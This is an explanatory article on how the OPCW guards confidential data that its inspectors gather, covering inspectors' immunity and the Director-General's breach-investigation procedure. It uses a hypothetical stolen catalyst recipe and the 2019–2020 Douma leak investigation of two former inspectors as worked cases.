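# Breach investigation and compensation when international inspectors mishandle confidential data

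## How inspectors come to hold secrets, and why they cannot ordinarily be sued

Some international agreements allow officials of an international organisation, known as a verification body, to enter factories, laboratories and military sites and check that a state or a firm is keeping its commitments. These inspectors see things that their hosts want to keep private, such as manufacturing methods or the layout of a military base, and sometimes the information gets out. Verification bodies differ a good deal in how they investigate such leaks and settle the resulting disputes, and in who bears the loss.

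The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful starting point because its members have written down their arrangements in detail. The treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries it out. Under *Article VIII*, the OPCW consists of a Conference in which every member state has a vote, an Executive Council of 41 members, and a Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat is the staff, including the inspectors, and is led by a Director-General. The treaty came into force on 29 April 1997 and had 191 States Parties (states bound by it) by August 2015, as the OPCW's former legal adviser Dojas records in *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (2015).

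Most earlier arms control treaties limited weapons that armies had already deployed, and so had little to do with private firms. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the United States Congress, explains that the Convention had to involve them because many chemicals with ordinary commercial uses are also ingredients of chemical weapons. The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, chosen for their toxicity, history in warfare and commercial use, according to the Indian government's guide *Fundamental Provisions*. Firms that handle these chemicals report to a government office, the National Authority. The state sends declarations to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit plants to check the declarations.

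### What an inspector can learn at a chemical plant

The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how a visit proceeds. Plant staff brief the team for up to three hours. The inspectors may then tour the site, read the records they consider relevant, interview employees with state representatives present, and ask for photographs and samples. The hosts take the photographs themselves, and usually the samples too. Analysis takes place on site where possible, but the team may send samples to outside laboratories. Within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, the team hands over its preliminary findings, with a list of the samples and copies of the written information it is taking away, and a representative of the state countersigns the document. After a leak, that document would show which written information and samples the team had taken from the plant, but not what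 an inspector had memorised.

An expert can learn a lot of confidential information during an inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment collected examples from industry analysts: container labels can reveal suppliers and the purity of raw materials, instrument panels can reveal the temperature and pressure of a process, and residue from a valve can reveal what other products a firm makes on the same line. The organisers of an American trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested the risk by asking a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant to gather as much proprietary information as he could while the rest of the team inspected. By looking around and reading plant records, he learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment reasonably thought this might be a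 worst case, since the engineer had two and a half days to gather information, did no inspection work, and had less supervision than his colleagues.

In a hypothetical case, a chemical firm in State A makes a product using a catalyst, a substance that speeds up or steers a chemical reaction, and keeps the catalyst's recipe secret. OPCW inspectors visit the plant. Some months later, a competitor in State B starts selling the same product at a lower price, apparently made with the same catalyst. The firm in State A estimates its loss at $40 million.

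This scenario is plausible. The Office of Technology Assessment lists "a new catalyst" as a typical trade secret, and firms often leave such things unpatented because a patent obliges them to publish the details and can be hard to enforce abroad. But trade secret law gives no protection against a rival who makes the same discovery independently, as the competitor in State B will presumably claim to have done. The sum can be compared with losses reported in a 1992 survey on industrial espionage, in which American chemical companies put a figure on six incidents that together cost them $86.25 million, or about $14 million each. Only eleven chemical companies replied, and nobody recorded how they calculated their losses, so the figure gives little more than an order of magnitude.

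### The fear of espionage during the negotiations

*The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991), written while the treaty was still being negotiated, reported a widely shared view that it could pose the highest risk of losing confidential information in the history of arms control. Chemical companies worried about business secrets, while governments worried about military ones, which some developing countries gave as their reason for resisting intrusive inspections. The large Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle and met the negotiators regularly, but pressed for limits. The European federation, for example, wanted to confine one proposed type of inspection to chemicals on the first schedule, partly to prevent leaks.

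Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment was less alarmed. It reasoned that a would-be spy would have to get onto the team that visited the right plant, know what to look for, and find it within the agreed limits of the inspection. Bribing an employee would almost certainly be easier and cheaper, and inspections would probably add only marginally to the espionage that chemical firms already faced. The office did see a difficulty in recruiting inspectors, since the people best qualified come from the chemical industry and some may hope to return to their old employers. Even if leaks are rare, they can still harm the firms that suffer them.

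### The rules that protect the information

In 1989, France proposed that the negotiators gather the rules on secrecy in one place. This led to the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annex has the same legal force as the treaty's articles. The Policy on Confidentiality, which the member states adopted in 1997, contains the detailed rules. The OPCW (2017) last revised it twenty years later.

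The first safeguard is to limit what inspectors collect. They may ask only for what their mandate requires, and they may not record information unrelated to the treaty that they learn by accident. The state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. In the invented case this should have been enough, because inspectors do not need a catalyst's recipe to see that a plant is not making nerve gas. The Office of Technology Assessment expected plants to be able to keep catalyst data undisclosed, and suggested protective measures as simple as taping over a label. But the state must still demonstrate compliance, and inspectors have a right to the records that they themselves deem relevant. If a firm keeps its recipe in the same file as its production figures, inspectors may see both. For some types of plant the OPCW therefore requires a facility agreement,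 which inspectors begin to draft on their first visit and which governs, among other things, the areas and records they may see on later visits.

Within the Technical Secretariat, staff see only the information their work requires. Each post has a written description of the access it carries, and the OPCW must tell a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. States can also reject individual inspectors, but they cannot remove one from a team once the OPCW has notified them of the inspection.

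Each staff member signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The Confidentiality Annex also forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no end date, so the duty outlasts the signed agreement. This could matter because a secret that took ten years to develop, the average for a new pesticide in the 1993 study, may still be worth selling in the sixth year after an inspector leaves.

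Confidential files carry one of three classification levels, according to the harm that disclosure would do.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudice to the Convention, or to the interests of a state, a firm or a person | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | Possible substantial damage to the same interests | Unpublished information about production processes, inspection reports |
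| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, process data and parameters, customer lists |

The state that supplies the information chooses the level. If it chooses none, the Director-General applies a provisional level and consults the state. The catalyst recipe would normally count as Highly Protected.

The draft that Greco described in 1991 instead sorted information by who might see it, and its strictest category was information that must never leave the plant. The final Policy on Confidentiality separates how sensitive information is from who may see it, so even a Highly Protected document goes to all States Parties if the Convention requires it. The old category survives as a practice. In most inspections the most sensitive papers may stay at the plant, where inspectors must treat them as Highly Protected,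 but the Technical Secretariat has nothing to classify. This keeps the recipe out of the files in The Hague, but if an inspector read it on site and remembered it, investigators would find no document there and no record of who had read it.

### Immunity from jurisdiction

Even if the firm is convinced that an inspector passed the recipe on, it ordinarily cannot sue him, or the OPCW as his employer, in the courts of State A. Immunity from jurisdiction protects an international organisation and its staff from national courts. It prevents the court from hearing the case but does not make the leak lawful.

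The OPCW's own immunity comes from Article VIII, which grants it the privileges and immunities "necessary for the exercise of its functions". Agreements with individual states spell these out, and by the end of August 2015 the organisation had signed 51 of them, of which 35 were in force. Some states also provide for immunity in domestic law, as the United Kingdom did in its *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (Immunities and Privileges) Order 2001* (2001). The OPCW's model agreement gives it immunity from all jurisdiction unless it expressly waives it. The agreement with the Netherlands, where the OPCW has its headquarters, gives it immunity for its official activities, with exceptions for certain claims over road accidents and for claims over death or personal injury, neither of which covers stolen trade secrets.

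Dojas observes that an immunity tied to an organisation's functions is in practice almost unlimited, as long as the organisation keeps to its mandate. He cites a Dutch employment dispute in which a claimant had already won a judgment against the OPCW. In 2007 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held that the claimant could not enforce that judgment against the organisation's property. The lower court had reached the same result, although its judge remarked that the OPCW had not made clear why it was claiming immunity in a case with no diplomatic interests at stake.

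Inspectors themselves have the immunities of diplomats while they are in the inspected state, and after they leave they keep immunity for acts they performed as part of their official functions. If an inspector sells a recipe after going home, the firm could argue that he has no immunity for the sale, since it is hardly an official function. The firm would still need a court with jurisdiction over him and evidence that he was the source. The Director-General can also waive an inspector's immunity, but the firm cannot force a waiver.

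Inspectors have immunity so that they can stay independent of the states they visit. Under Article VIII, staff may take no instructions from any government, and governments must not try to influence them. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts immunity among the conditions for impartial inspection. If State A's courts could try inspectors, State A could put pressure on the people who are supposed to report on it. The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw that a state breaking the treaty might accuse honest inspectors of espionage to frighten them off. These are good reasons for immunity, but it also protects dishonest inspectors, and whoever owned the secret bears the loss.

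### The firm and its state

The firm in State A also has no standing under the treaty. The state decides what is confidential, objects to inspectors and countersigns their findings. Only an allegation by a State Party obliges the Director-General to investigate without first weighing the evidence. The complainant in the OPCW's procedure for confidentiality disputes is also a state. The Policy on Confidentiality does consider damage to "a commercial firm" when classifying a document, but this gives the firm no right to complain if the document is leaked.

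Greco noticed in 1991 that the draft annex did not mention proposals from the companies that inspectors would visit. He doubted that it should mention them, and suggested instead that states take the companies' views into account where necessary. The final Confidentiality Annex omits even this. The firm must therefore persuade its own government to act, and the government may have other concerns, such as its relations with State B.

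If State A does take up the case, the firm's prospects depend on who investigates, who rules on any disagreement between the OPCW and State A about what happened, and who pays the $40 million. It is unclear who should investigate because the recipe could have come from an inspector, from officials of another state that received OPCW documents, or from the firm's own employees. It is also unclear who would pay, because the Confidentiality Annex excludes any liability of the OPCW for breaches by its staff.

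## How the OPCW investigates a suspected breach

When OPCW information leaks, the organisation's Director-General investigates. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex creates this duty, and Part IX of the Policy on Confidentiality sets out the procedure, which consists of an investigation, interim measures to limit the damage, a report, and action on the findings.

### Breaches and violations

Under the OPCW's Policy, a breach of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, a government or a private body, whatever the intention or the consequences. An inspector who emails a plant diagram to the wrong address commits a breach even if the recipient deletes it unread. A violation of confidentiality obligations is a failure to follow the handling rules that creates a clear risk of unauthorised disclosure, such as leaving a file of process data in a hotel lobby.

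Breaches and violations overlap a good deal, and an inspector who sold a recipe would normally be guilty of both. To prove a breach, investigators must show that the information reached someone who had no right to it, while for a violation they need only show that somebody broke the rules and put the information at risk. Nobody saw the catalyst recipe being passed on, so investigators may be able to prove only a violation. This would matter later, because the Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity only after a serious breach.

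Theft by hackers fits these definitions less well. In its annual report for 2023, the OPCW (2024) counted more than 3,600 attempts to hack its accounts and more than 4,500 phishing emails. If one of these had succeeded and the hacker had copied the recipe, it is debatable whether anyone would have "disclosed" it. But an employee who had let the hacker in by ignoring the security rules would still have committed a violation.

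### What starts an investigation

The Director-General must investigate promptly if there is "sufficient indication" that someone has violated a duty to protect confidential information. The Policy defines this as a reasonable belief based on facts that one can state, which is more than a hunch but less than proof. The suspect may be an employee, a contractor, an official of a member state or anyone else with authorised access.

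The Confidentiality Annex lets the Director-General judge whether the indication of a breach is sufficient. The Policy narrows this discretion a little by requiring the Director-General to act when, for instance, there is a reasonable possibility of a disclosure that could harm a commercial firm or give one a selective advantage. A firm that wrote directly to the OPCW with good evidence might therefore prompt an investigation, but it could not insist on one.

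A State Party can require an investigation by making its allegation in writing. As far as it can, it describes the information, the time and place of the leak, and the damage that has occurred or may follow. These details are desirable but not compulsory, and the Director-General has to investigate even an allegation with few details. State A would do well to send more than the minimum, which might include the date of the inspection, a list of the papers the team took away, the date the competitor's product appeared, and the firm's estimate of its $40 million loss. It should probably describe the catalyst only in general terms in this letter, since a fuller description would reveal the secret to more people.

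The duty to investigate is limited, because the Director-General can close the case after a preliminary review. At this stage, investigators assess whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to conclude that a violation had occurred. They do not yet have to decide whether the evidence is reliable.

State A's letter could be entirely true and still fail even this test, because the competitor may have discovered the catalyst independently or bought the recipe from one of the firm's employees. A laboratory analysis that found the same unusual impurity in both products would make copying more likely, but would not connect it to the OPCW. To show that connection, State A would need evidence such as a mistake in the competitor's process that also appears in the one document the inspectors copied, and nowhere else.

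If there is no prima facie case, the Director-General may consult State A or close the investigation and report that finding. A state that remains dissatisfied after further consultations can take the matter to the Confidentiality Commission, the OPCW's body for settling such disputes.

### What the investigators can do

Suppose State A does have such a document, and the case goes ahead. The Director-General then notifies the Executive Council that an investigation is in progress, but may give details only if State A agrees. The investigators can examine OPCW files, interview staff in confidence, and study any material that states supply. They can also ask a state how it has handled information from the OPCW, and the state must then name the individuals who received it. This is useful if the recipe was in a document that the OPCW had sent to several governments.

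The investigators may consult industry representatives whom a state has nominated, which is the only way the firm can take part in the procedure. State A could therefore nominate the firm's chemists to explain why the recipe is valuable and how they recognised it in a rival's product.

The Director-General must also inform any staff member involved, immediately and in writing, of a decision to proceed with an investigation. The Policy is unclear on whether this notice must come before or after the preliminary review. The order could matter because the powers under Part IX to suspend an employee or block access to files begin only once there is a prima facie case. An inspector who learned of the investigation before then would have time to delete messages.

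Staff must provide factual information relevant to the investigation and their duties, but the investigators may not coerce anyone. They have no power to search the competitor's offices in State B or question its employees. State B must help only "to the extent possible", and it may be reluctant to help prove that one of its own companies is profiting from a stolen secret.

If the investigation lasts longer than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone entitled to the full final report, except the suspects. The progress report describes the work so far and explains the delay. If obstacles prove too great, the Director-General may end the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case. The final report has no deadline. One investigation lasted about seven months, from July 2019 to February 2020, according to the OPCW's *Report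 of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020).

### Interim measures

During the investigation, the Director-General can remove a suspected employee from certain work, deny them access to certain information, or stop their salary and benefits. If the case appears serious, the employee can also be temporarily suspended. A registered letter gives the employee the reasons for the decision and explains how to challenge it. The right to challenge matters because stopping someone's salary before anyone has tested the evidence is a severe step.

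The Director-General has much less power over anyone outside the Technical Secretariat. If a state seems to be responsible, the Director-General can propose measures to the Executive Council, which decides. If the suspect is a private person or a company, the Director-General can consult the government concerned and ask for its support, though in some cases the Council must approve first. The firm in State A would most like the competitor to stop using the catalyst, since each month of the competitor's sales adds to the firm's losses. Only State B could order that during the investigation, and only if its law allowed.

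### The investigation report

The Director-General prepares the report in two versions. The full version sets out the facts in detail and goes to those directly involved, including the state that made the allegation and any staff member the report implicates. The edited version omits confidential material and irrelevant private details about staff. Any State Party may ask for it, and the Director-General summarises it in a yearly report on confidentiality to the Conference.

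The firm has no right to either version of the report. State A will receive the full report, but it will be classified, which may limit what State A can pass on to the firm. This is awkward because the firm is best able to spot errors in the investigators' account of its chemistry.

If the investigators find a breach, the report should assess how severe it was. The Policy lists four considerations:

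- whether the breach was deliberate, accidental or negligent
- whether it violated the Policy, or a specific undertaking such as a secrecy agreement or a facility agreement
- how much actual or potential damage it did to anyone concerned
- how much private advantage anyone gained from it, such as a competitive advantage

The Policy does not assign weights to these considerations or define when a breach is "serious", although waiver of immunity depends on whether it is. The Director-General would have to decide case by case whether, for example, a careless email that cost a firm $40 million or a deliberate leak that harmed nobody was serious.

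The assessment of damage could be valuable to the firm. States are supposed to advise the investigators on the degree and nature of the harm, so State A can submit the firm's figures. But the Policy does not require the Director-General to test the estimate or arrive at a sum. A report that described the damage as "substantial" would satisfy the rules, and the $40 million would remain the firm's own claim.

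Suppose the investigators discover that one inspector emailed notes on the recipe from the plant to his private account. He travelled to State B twice in the following months. He says he wanted the notes to finish his inspection report and denies giving them to anyone. The competitor refuses to answer questions, and State B replies that it has no legal power to compel answers.

On this evidence, the Director-General would have good grounds to find a violation, because the inspector ignored the handling rules and created a clear risk of disclosure. A breach would be harder to establish, because the trips to State B are suspicious but do not show that he disclosed the recipe to anyone. State A would then have a report confirming that an inspector endangered the secret, but not establishing how the competitor got it. If the investigators had cleared him completely, the report would have had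 to include a statement exonerating him.

### What can follow from the report

The consequences depend mainly on who was responsible.

| Responsible party | Possible consequences | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Serving staff member | Discipline under the staff rules | The Director-General, subject to appeal |
| Former staff member | Written censure, a ban on future OPCW employment, loss of financial or other entitlements | The Director-General |
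| Serving or former staff member, after a serious breach | Waiver of immunity, then possible legal proceedings | The Director-General, subject to appeal, then national authorities |
| Private person or firm | Legal action under national law | The state with jurisdiction |
| State Party or its officials | A full account of how the state handled the information, legal action at home, further action by the Executive Council | That state and the Council |

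When disciplining serving staff, the Director-General considers the severity of the breach and the individual's share of responsibility. Penalties for former staff are mostly mild, such as a letter of censure or a ban on working for the OPCW again. An inspector who had sold a recipe for a large sum and retired would have little reason to fear either.

Losing financial entitlements, such as money from the OPCW's Provident Fund (the Policy's example), might hurt more. The OPCW spent part of 2024 preparing to join the United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund from January 2025 (OPCW, 2025), and a Director-General may find it harder to withhold benefits that an outside fund administers. The Director-General can punish former staff without asking the Joint Disciplinary Committee for a recommendation, which makes the process quicker but removes a check on the decision.

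The provision on private firms covers a company that caused a breach and also one that "derived particular advantage" from it. If the investigation established that an OPCW employee had leaked the recipe, State B might therefore have to take legal action against the competitor, even if the competitor had not asked for the information. Depending on State B's law, that could help the firm in State A more than any punishment of the inspector. But under the Policy each state decides which legal measures are necessary, and State B would have an interest in doing little.

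A state that leaks confidential documents it received from the OPCW violates its duties under the Convention, and the Director-General may raise the matter with the Executive Council. When a breach involves only the interests and actions of states, the Director-General informs those states of the outcome.

The investigation should also produce proposals to prevent another leak, whatever it finds about individuals. The Director-General can change the Technical Secretariat's working procedures without delay, but the Conference must approve changes to the Policy. In the catalyst case, an obvious reform would be to block inspectors from sending files to private email accounts.

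### Waiver of immunity

Waiver of immunity is the most drastic response, because it exposes the inspector to a national court. The Confidentiality Annex reserves it for serious breaches, and the Policy also requires that investigators have established the individual's responsibility and that the breach has caused damage.

The inspector who emailed the notes to himself would keep his immunity because the report found no breach. The damage condition also protects some people who clearly intended to sell a secret. If the police intercepted a recipe before the buyer could use it, the leak would have threatened damage without necessarily causing any. The Director-General considers potential damage when assessing a breach's severity, but the condition for waiving immunity refers to damage that someone has suffered.

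Individual responsibility may be the hardest condition to meet. An investigator trying to prove that an inspector sold a recipe would want to see his bank and telephone records, which the police can often obtain and the OPCW usually cannot. But the police may be unable to use their ordinary powers against the inspector while he has immunity, so the Director-General has to establish responsibility without the police powers that a waiver would make available. National police can still investigate the competitor, who has no immunity, but this again requires State B to take an interest.

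Waiver also only removes an obstacle. Prosecutors still need a court with jurisdiction over the inspector and a law that makes his conduct an offence. In the catalyst case, several countries might have a claim:

- State A, where he obtained the recipe, may treat the theft of trade secrets as a crime, but he has left the country and State A might have to seek his extradition.
- State B, where the buyer is, could prosecute the sale, if its law covers the secrets of a foreign firm and its authorities are willing.
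- The Netherlands, where he works, may have jurisdiction if he passed on the recipe there.
- His home country may be able to prosecute its citizens for what they do abroad, though it may limit this to certain crimes.

A country's law against leaking official secrets might not cover a leak by an OPCW inspector. The law may protect only that state's own secrets or apply only to its own officials, and an inspector is an international civil servant. It is possible that no country has both jurisdiction and a suitable offence, or that two countries both want to try the inspector.

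The Policy deals with this problem mainly through consultation. Before waiving immunity, the Director-General should discuss in confidence which country could act, and should check whether the inspector's secrecy agreement would be useful in court. After a waiver, a state with jurisdiction should start proceedings if the Director-General or the injured state asks it to. States should also pass any laws this requires, but the Policy does not specify what those laws should contain, and each state decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction. The Conference may consider a common arrangement, which would be the natural way to close these gaps.

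If the inspector lives in a country outside the Convention, the Director-General can ask the Executive Council or the Conference for authority to encourage that country to act. This is a minor problem today because the OPCW had 193 States Parties at the end of 2024, which leaves few countries where an inspector could take refuge.

The firm wants money rather than a conviction, but it might be unable to sue even if the Director-General waives the inspector's immunity. The Annex refers to immunity from jurisdiction, which would cover a lawsuit for damages as well as a criminal trial, while the Policy's step on waiver refers to "immunity from prosecution". A Director-General might therefore waive immunity for a criminal case only. The inspector can also appeal against a waiver, which could delay either kind of case.

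### The Director-General's conflict of interest

The Director-General is primarily responsible for protecting confidential information and issues the directives on how to handle it. The same person judges whether there is reason to investigate, directs the investigation, issues the report, punishes staff and decides whether to waive their immunity. The Director-General is also responsible for the OPCW's reputation, which depends on states and companies trusting it with their secrets.

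This gives the Director-General an incentive to find no breach, since finding one would show that their own system had failed. Once a leak is public, the Director-General may instead have an incentive to blame a single dishonest employee and overlook bad management. A conscientious Director-General could resist both temptations, but the firm in State A would have to take this on trust.

The procedure is harder to apply if the suspect is the Director-General. The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex binds both the Director-General and the staff to secrecy, but Part IX names only the Director-General to lead an investigation. It is also unclear who would waive immunity. A schedule of British legislation, *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, grants the Director-General an ambassador's immunity from legal process unless "the Organisation" waives it, but the Annex gives the Director-General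 the power to waive immunity.

Keeping the investigation inside the organisation has practical advantages. An outside investigator would have to see the catalyst recipe, or learn a good deal about it, to judge whether it had leaked, and one appointed by State A or State B would have a conflict of interest. The Director-General already has authority over the staff and the files, and can act quickly.

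The Policy also contains safeguards. The Director-General cannot ignore a state's allegation, must notify the Executive Council of a prima facie case that affects a state, and must give the complaining state the full report. That state can then go to the Confidentiality Commission. These safeguards are real, but they mostly depend on a state having complained. If the Technical Secretariat finds signs of a leak that no government knows about, the Director-General can decide that the signs are insufficient, and probably no one would object.

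The Director-General may delegate the investigative work to a senior official. Deputy Director-General Melono did this work in the investigation that began in 2019, and she told member states that two external investigators had assisted her (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). Outsiders make it harder to suppress evidence. However, the Policy does not require external investigators, and the Director-General chose the two who assisted Melono. She also submitted her report to the Director-General, who remains personally responsible for what a delegate does.

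Another safeguard is the OPCW's Office of Internal Oversight, which audits the confidentiality system and must stay separate from the units that operate it. Its independence has limits. According to the OPCW, the office sends the results of its misconduct investigations to the Director-General so that management can decide what to do. The office also helped management review the confidentiality rules in 2020 (OPCW, 2021). Auditors know where rules fail, so their advice was probably useful, but it meant they helped shape a system they are supposed to judge from outside.

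### What the OPCW discloses about breaches

The Director-General must report to the Conference each year on how the Technical Secretariat handles confidential information. Under Part X of the Policy, this report should estimate how many confidential items the Secretariat received, produced, stored and distributed. It should also cover losses, breaches or alleged breaches by staff, and the action that followed, without revealing anything confidential. Readers could use these figures to begin to estimate how often information is lost or mishandled.

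The OPCW's general annual reports give much less detail. For 2020, the OPCW mentioned investigations into potential breaches but gave no number. It counted more than 25 investigations in 2021 (OPCW, 2022) and, in a draft of its next report, 21 in 2022 (OPCW, 2023). Both figures combine potential breaches with cyber incidents and other security problems, so neither shows how many breaches there were.

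In 2023 the Office of Confidentiality and Security, which protects confidential information, investigated 26 incidents that turned out to be breaches. Of these, 25 arose from States Parties' errors in handling such information, and the OPCW judged that none of the 25 had a high impact. It did not describe the other breach. In 2024 the number of incidents involving errors by states fell to 10, after the office had trained officials at regional meetings. The training may well have helped, though a single year's fall is weak evidence. The OPCW gave no figure for breaches by its own staff in 2024.

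These numbers suggest that most of the breaches the OPCW detects are mistakes by governments. They are weaker evidence that espionage is rare. Someone is likely to notice when an official sends a document through the wrong channel, but memorising a recipe leaves no trace, and its loss would probably not appear in the figures unless a government complained.

The OPCW mentioned no waiver of immunity in the confidentiality sections of its annual reports for 2020 to 2024. This does not prove that there was none, because those sections do not describe the punishment of individuals. The published report of the 2019 to 2020 investigation is better evidence because it concerned individuals. The OPCW concluded that two former inspectors had committed serious and deliberate breaches, but it announced only more training and a review of its rules, and did not mention a waiver.

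## The Douma leak investigation and the tribunal ruling against the OPCW

The investigation of 2019 and 2020 is the best documented case in which the OPCW has applied its breach procedure to its own staff. The leaked document was an engineer's study of two gas cylinders in Syria, and it caused a dispute because it contradicted the OPCW's findings about a chemical attack. No company lost a trade secret, but the same rules would apply if one lost, for example, a catalyst recipe. One of the two men the OPCW accused later won a case against it.

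### The leaked study

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apparent chemical attack in Douma, a town near Damascus. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In its final report of 1 March 2019, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that it was probably chlorine. In 2023 a second OPCW team, which had a mandate to identify those responsible, blamed the Syrian air force.

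Two yellow cylinders were important evidence. One lay on a bed, apparently after crashing through the roof, and the other lay on a balcony above a hole into the room below. If an aircraft had dropped them, suspicion would fall on the government, but rebels could have placed them by hand to stage an attack. The Fact-Finding Mission consulted three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had assisted the mission from its command post in Damascus, wrote a separate study dated 27 February 2019. He concluded that someone had more probably placed both cylinders by hand.

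Fernando Arias, the Director-General at the time, later said that the first sign of a leak came in March 2019, according to Al-Bab's *Questions of Confidentiality*, a chapter of an online book critical of people who deny the Syrian chemical attacks. Around 13 May, the study appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics. Two days later, the OPCW suspended Henderson, whose contract was about to end, and escorted him out of its headquarters.

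Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, may already have had a copy. Al-Bab compares Henderson's study with a letter that Russia sent to the OPCW on 26 April, and finds sentences that make the same points in the same order with slightly different wording. A resemblance this close is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not show who supplied the copy. The OPCW's published findings do not mention the letter. This omission matters because if Russia had the study in April, the website was not the first outside recipient.

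### The investigation

After a preliminary enquiry, Arias opened the formal investigation in July 2019. The investigators interviewed 29 people, including current or former staff and people from outside the organisation. They taped the formal interviews when witnesses agreed, and collected emails and other electronic evidence. In its report of February 2020, the OPCW called the two suspects Inspector A and Inspector B to protect their identities and right to due process.

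Inspector A was Henderson and Inspector B was Brendan Whelan, an organic chemist. Both had joined the OPCW in its first years, risen to team leader, left, and later returned at a lower grade. Whelan left for the second time in August 2018 and Henderson in May 2019, so both suspects were former employees when the formal investigation began.

The OPCW offered to pay for Henderson and Whelan to come to The Hague and comment on the draft report. Henderson did not reply. Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered incompatible with its procedures. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them*, a later article on the same site, describes these as questions and demands about the procedure and scope of the investigation. The OPCW concluded that both men had refused to cooperate despite a duty to do so.

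### The findings against Henderson

The strongest evidence against Henderson was a USB drive he gave to university professors. In July 2018 he approached companies without authorisation about an engineering study of the cylinders, and the leader of the Fact-Finding Mission told him to stop contacting outsiders. In August he engaged the professors anyway and told them that they were working officially for the OPCW. He met them twice while on leave and gave them the drive, which he said contained only open-source material. Investigators found documents and images on it that the OPCW classified as Highly Protected at the time. He had also exchanged drafts with the professors through his personal Gmail account.

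Henderson had some authority for this work, because a senior official gave him written permission in September 2018 to work with a university. Henderson has since said the official was the OPCW's Director of Inspectorate. According to the OPCW, Henderson misled the official, who did not know about the team leader's order and understood that the professors would receive only open-source material. The permission might weaken the charge that Henderson worked without his managers' knowledge, but permission to share open-source material could not have covered Highly Protected files.

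The OPCW found Henderson responsible for a breach and a violation, because he had disclosed confidential information to people with no need to know it and had broken the handling rules. It also found that he had failed to act with integrity and transparency, as its Code of Conduct requires.

Investigators would be unlikely to get evidence this good in the catalyst case. The professors gave their account and the investigators were able to examine the drive, but a competitor in State B that had bought a stolen recipe would have every reason to stay silent and destroy the copy.

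Even so, the investigators could not establish how Henderson's study had reached the website. Henderson told officials that he was surprised by its publication but happy that the information was public. He admitted distributing the study but refused to name the recipients. At least seven colleagues with no need to know its contents had seen it, the professors had received drafts, and Arias had told Henderson to submit it to the OPCW team that identifies attackers. Any of these people could have passed it on. The OPCW found insufficient evidence that Henderson had sent it to the website.

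### The findings against Whelan

Whelan was the main author of the first draft of the Fact-Finding Mission's interim report, and he objected when senior officials changed it. The OPCW says he then confirmed in writing that he agreed with the version it published in July 2018. He left at the end of August, six months before the final report. The investigators found that he kept approaching staff to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, including some who had no need to know it.

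This counted as a breach, but the recipients the OPCW describes were members of its own Technical Secretariat, who were also bound to secrecy. A secret is much less likely to spread through such a conversation than from a drive full of files at a university.

The evidence that Whelan helped publish Henderson's study was circumstantial. He knew about the study before it appeared online, although Henderson had finished it more than five months after Whelan left. A month before the leak, Whelan also referred a staff member to an article on the same website that criticised the final report. The OPCW again found the evidence insufficient.

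Whelan later took his complaints outside the organisation. In October 2019, under the pseudonym "Alex", he presented his case to an invited panel in Brussels, and from late November WikiLeaks published ten documents about the Douma investigation. According to Al-Bab, the Brussels presentation was an apparently flagrant breach, and its *Questions of Confidentiality* says the OPCW widened its investigation because of the WikiLeaks documents. However, the OPCW's published findings concern Whelan's contacts with OPCW staff, the last of which was in August 2019, and mention neither Brussels nor WikiLeaks.

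### The harm and the penalties

The OPCW briefly explained why it considered both men's breaches serious. It said Henderson's study looked like an official report but was a personal document, which he had written without seeing much of the evidence. It added that others had used the study to question the organisation's competence and credibility.

This argument is reasonable against Henderson, who wrote the study and gave it to people who should not have had it. It is weak against Whelan, because he did not write the study, the investigators could not show that he had published it, and the OPCW did not identify any separate damage from his conversations with colleagues.

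In its assessment, the OPCW cited damage only to itself. It did not name a firm or state that had lost anything, estimate the harm in money, or suggest that either man had profited. The Policy's criteria of damage and private advantage are easier to apply to an inspector who sells a recipe than to one who believes his employer has published a false report.

The OPCW's report named no penalties. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a summary of a podcast sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from future employment there. Whelan says in an article for the news site The Grayzone that the ban is for life. Al-Bab reports that the OPCW also censured Henderson. These penalties are mild for breaches that the OPCW considered deliberate and serious, but it has few other penalties to use against former staff.

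The OPCW also promised reforms to prevent leaks. It introduced compulsory confidentiality training for the whole Technical Secretariat and required each employee to make a yearly declaration about their obligations. It began comparing its confidentiality rules with those of six other international organisations and reviewing its Code of Conduct. It did not announce any change in how it informs suspects of the charges against them, or in how it deals with staff who think one of its reports is wrong.

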